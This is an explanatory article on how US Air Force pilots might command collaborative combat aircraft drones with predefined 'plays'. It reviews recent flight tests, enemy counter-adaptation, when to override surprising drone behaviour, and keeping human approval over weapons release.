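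Commanding even one drone can overload a pilot if the controls are poorly suited to the task. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood, an executive at the drone maker General Atomics, who had flown in a jet with a control tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division at the time thought a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final answer.

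A pilot in combat may have little attention left for the drones. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Major Greg Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), describes a pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy fighter and can give the drones only one input every five minutes. At 500 knots, a drone covers about 42 nautical miles in that time. If the pilot instructs four drones one at a time, each receives an instruction every 20 minutes, whereas a single play for all four could reach each drone every five minutes.

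Plays are also harder to use against an enemy pilot, who will watch what the drones do and change tactics. The vehicles in the NASA experiment were not trying to defeat the plays.

### What pilots have flown

The tests so far have been much simpler than that. On 21 October 2025, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and the electronics company L3Harris flew an F-22 fighter with an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI's MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*. The pilot used a tablet to direct the drone through a mock mission over Nevada. The main purpose was to test whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably.

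A more ambitious test followed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, on 13 February 2026 according to BriefGlance's *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software* (2026). The F-22 pilot again used a tablet, this time to change the MQ-20's waypoints and to order tactical manoeuvres and a combat air patrol. Military Times (2026), drawing on a company release, adds that the drone simulated attacks on airborne threats and used its own sensors to make some decisions.

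The first such test with an actual CCA came in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, the CCA built by Anduril. The drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Both CCA designs had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters' pilots had not controlled them.

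By November, CCAs had also flown in formation with each other and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). The CCAs used Shield AI's Hivemind software.

The Air Force is buying uncrewed combat aircraft while it continues to test them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that Anduril and General Atomics both received production contracts in June. Anduril's drone fired a missile in July and General Atomics' YFQ-42A did so in November, each at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and $150 million more for advance procurement. As of early December, both drones were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise that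 month, and the Air Force planned to release only limited details about it.

Estimates of the fleet's eventual size differ. In June the Air Force's goal was more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade, while *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) gives a figure of at least 500 by 2032. Those aircraft belong to the programme's first phase. *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026) reports that as many as six designs could advance in the second phase, whose concept stage might end by May 2027.

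### Were the commands plays?

The public accounts do not establish that these commands were plays. Changing a waypoint is not calling a play. A combat air patrol is closer to one, and it was one of the three mission types in the task model that Miller and colleagues designed in 2002. But nobody has published which details the February patrol order specified, which it left to the drone, or whether the pilot had rehearsed it under that name.

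The Air Force called the F-22 pilot in the October test a "quarterback", the same comparison that inspired playbooks. The term describes the pilot's role and isn't evidence that the orders worked like football plays. The pilot directed a single drone in all three F-22 tests, so none of them tested giving one order to a whole team.

These tests do show that a pilot can order a task, as plays require, and leave much of the flying to the drone's software. Plays will probably come later, because the tasks that make them up must first work reliably. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), the commander of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit compares preparing the software to training a student pilot, who learns to hold position and avoid traffic before attempting complicated tactics.

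### What a play offers a pilot

A pilot can call a play in a few words, which matters when their hands and eyes are busy. *Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS and three serving military officers, comes close to proposing a playbook by recommending "preconstructed mission sets" that a pilot can assign quickly as threats change.

In the example, two F-35s, each with four CCAs, sweep for enemy fighters. The flight leader learns that there are more enemy aircraft than expected and orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy patrol while the crewed fighters pull back and regroup. If "jam and harass" is already defined for the drones, she can give the order and focus on getting away.

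A play also needs the data link only briefly. Once the drones have received the call, they can continue through jamming that would interrupt a stream of waypoints or a negotiation about roles. This works only if each drone stores on board the parts of the play it needs, including the conditions for stopping.

Rehearsal is probably the strongest argument for plays. According to the Air Force officers in Cantwell's account, pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as they could get. After repeatedly seeing the software do what it should, especially in simulators, they asked for less data, and their mental workload fell. The officers report this from experience and give no measurements, but it fits Miller's argument about plays and trust. Other crews in a large strike force benefit too, because everyone near the drones has to trust them to stay at their assigned altitudes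 and keep their distance, even those who aren't directing them.

The way the Air Force buys software could weaken this advantage. It has bought the mission software separately from the aircraft so that it can update the software easily (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In flight tests, General Atomics' drone used software from Collins Aerospace, while Anduril's used software from Shield AI. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* also mentions a continuing competition among three other firms. The Experimental Operations Unit hopes to receive improved software the day after it flies and reports faults.

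Quick software fixes are welcome, but a pilot may rehearse a play many times and then call it a few days later on a version that behaves differently. Drones from different makers may also carry out the same play differently. The Air Force could keep each play's definition stable and test every update against it. If an update changes what a pilot would see, the pilot needs to rehearse the play again.

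### What the enemy can learn

An air force can study radar tracks of its enemy's plays, just as football teams study recordings of their opponents. Once it recognises the opening moves of a play, it can predict the rest more easily.

Penney suggests, for example, using cheap drones as "missile sinks" that draw enemy fire away from crewed aircraft. This works only if the enemy shoots at them. An enemy who has seen the play before may hold fire and wait for the fighters. The enemy may also provoke a play. If the drones always chase an aircraft that approaches from the north, the enemy can send one from that direction to pull them away from the fighters they should be protecting. CSIS mentions a human precedent from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force used new methods to bait German fighters into battle.

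An enemy may find drones easier to study than human squadrons. Penney points out that a replacement drone can have exactly the same skills as the one that was lost, which is an advantage over training a new pilot. But an enemy who finds a weakness in one drone has probably found it in every drone with the same software. And if drones have to carry the playbook in case the link fails, the enemy could recover part of it from one that crashes in enemy territory.

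Abandoning plays would not remove the problem of predictability. *Search* notes that people can measure a trained model's tendencies, and an enemy with enough observations could presumably estimate some of them too. Negotiated roles may be less predictable, but the pilot often won't have time to negotiate.

A better remedy is to vary how the drones carry out each play. Pilots and nearby crews need to know details such as the drones' altitude limits, when they will leave and which area they will cover. A play can fix these details and let the software vary others, such as the side from which the drones approach. The pilot can also occasionally break the pattern to mislead the enemy.

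This advice is based on reasoning rather than trial results. The flight tests used simulated engagements and digital targets, and the published accounts don't describe an enemy who faced the same play several times. A useful experiment would have skilled opponents fly against a small playbook for a week and measure how quickly its advantage declined.

### When a surprise is correct

Varying a play's details makes it harder for the enemy to predict, but also more likely to surprise the pilot. Search argues that pilots should expect such surprises. Aircrews usually treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which is usually correct for conventional software. The software in these drones doesn't always follow a script, so its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". Search writes that if operators cancel everything they don't understand, the Air Force might as well buy remotely controlled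 drones or missiles.

Search's own experience shows how hard this is to put into practice. In autumn 2025, Search was responsible for overriding a CCA if necessary. On the software's first live flight in a CCA, it had to hold an altitude and airspeed and stay inside an area on a map, so it had to work out which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn. Search put the aircraft on a heading chosen before the flight, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn causing a collision. An expert was on call throughout, which a combat pilot can't count on.

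In that case the surprise was a mistake, and the safe response was a simple order agreed in advance. In Search's hypothetical example of a possibly useful surprise, a drone is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human would adjust the route slightly, but the drone might cut across the corner to cover more ground. The pilot then has to decide whether the drone has found a better route or misunderstood the boundary.

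Search wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" that would help with such decisions and apply to every aircraft with this kind of software. It would differ from existing manuals in several ways:

- It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, not for a person.
- It would express the risk as a probability, drawing on simulator results that show where the software is reliable.
- It would count a task as harder if it needs frequent commands and the operator has little attention to spare.
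- It would set out what the operator is responsible for as conditions change.

Search does not want senior leaders to dictate how units use the drones, and considers "expect the unexpected" too vague to be useful. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals. Search has reviewed them and finds that the available guidance still doesn't teach operators to tell a clever action from a fault.

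Search gives no formula for when to intervene, but a calculation shows why probabilities would help. Suppose that letting a mistake continue would do nine times as much harm as cancelling a good manoeuvre. The pilot should then intervene if the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The pilot should therefore quickly override a strange turn close to another aircraft, but may not need to over empty desert. Few pilots could work this out in combat, so someone has to do it beforehand and turn the results into rules that pilots can remember.

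Plays could supply some of those rules. If the patrol play requires the drone to stay out of the closed corner, the pilot only has to check whether it has entered, and can let it follow a strange route inside the permitted area. The pilot doesn't have to judge the software's tactics, but the drone will sometimes miss a better action outside the limits. That seems acceptable in a crowded sky. Designers can set wider limits where a drone is far from friendly aircraft.

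However, Search observes that software trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support task in an area of a different shape. A play's name is therefore a less reliable guide to how well the software will perform. A pilot who has seen a patrol play succeed a hundred times may trust it in conditions that look similar to a person but differ from those in the software's training. The reliability ratings in Search's manual would need to cover both each play and the conditions in which a pilot calls it.

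### Who should call the play?

A person on the ground or in a larger aircraft could command the uncrewed aircraft instead of the pilot, and may have more attention to give. In a test that the Air Force announced in February 2026, a General Atomics CCA flew for more than four hours under a ground operator. Search estimates that one person could manage hundreds of drones patrolling fixed areas, but only one drone when landing it with a joystick.

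CSIS uses a fictional regional war to compare command from the cockpit with command from an operations centre. The better choice depends on the mission. A pilot can respond faster to local changes, while a centre has a wider view and can concentrate aircraft where they are most needed.

| Mission | Where CSIS would place command | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping for enemy fighters or suppressing air defences | Cockpit | The situation changes suddenly |
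| Defending a large area from aircraft and missiles | Air defence commander, on the ground or in a radar aircraft | Many land, sea and air weapons have to work together |
| Striking supply lines | Operations centre | Target selection and timing need wide coordination |
| Searching an area for mobile targets and attacking them | Cockpit | The flight leader finds targets along the way |
| Supporting troops in close combat | Controller with the ground troops | That person can follow the battle on the ground |

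The scenarios illustrate the argument without testing it, but the distinction between cockpit and operations centre is useful. Plays have the clearest advantage in the cockpit, where the person has the least time. An operations centre can spend longer planning and may be able to negotiate details. But CSIS expects the drones to need preplanned mission profiles for strikes on supply lines, so a centre would still need something like plays.

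Trouble can arise when the flight leader and an operations centre both need the same drones. In another CSIS example, F-35s and CCAs are sweeping for enemy fighters when an operations centre learns of a threat to a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. It redirects the drones and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. This may be the right decision for the whole force, but the flight leader could be in the middle of a play that depends on those drones. A shared playbook would let the centre see which play it was interrupting and give the pilot a prepared way to continue with fewer aircraft. The team also needs to agree before take-off on a rule for whose decision takes priority.

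### What a pilot can approve in advance

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers these aircraft, according to Search. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot as it is fired.

The U.S. Air Force's rule for CCAs is stricter. In its statement on the July missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service promises that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator will decide to release one. In the same statement, a general says the test showed that the drone could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The promise and the remark are compatible if the pilot decides to attack a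 particular target and the drone then handles the steps, but they conflict if the parameters are so broad that the drone chooses what to shoot.

Search expects the software to eventually control the whole flight, from engine start to landing, except for selecting targets and using weapons. The division of work below is an inference from that expectation and the Air Force's statement, not an official list.

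| Decision | Can the pilot settle it when calling the play? |
|---|---|
| Route, formation and use of sensors | Yes, within the limits that nearby aircraft rely on |
| When to leave because of low fuel or a lost link | Yes |
| Getting a missile ready | Probably, because a person still decides whether to release it |
| Firing at a target the pilot has identified | Possibly, with strict limits on time and place |
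| Choosing a target and firing at it | No |

The fourth decision is the difficult one. NASA's Prosecute Target play avoided it by having the operator launch the missile. A CCA pilot might instead identify an enemy aircraft, approve the shot and let the drone choose when to fire. Ninety seconds later, a friendly aircraft may be flying next to the target. If the drone fires then, it is acting on approval the pilot gave for a different situation.

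A play can reduce this risk by specifying when an approval ends. The approval might lapse after 30 seconds, if the drone loses track of the target, or if another aircraft comes too close. But short limits require the pilot to approve more often, which takes attention and can lead to complacent approval out of habit.

Designers must decide whether a pilot's approval of an attack remains valid if the link is lost. The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking targets after communications failed, unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. It did not rule out an attack on a target the pilot had chosen before losing contact. But if approval remains valid, nobody can call off the attack when circumstances change. If it lapses, the enemy has another reason to jam the link, because doing so can stop an attack.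 The Air Force's promise that a human operator keeps command "at all times" suggests that approval should lapse.
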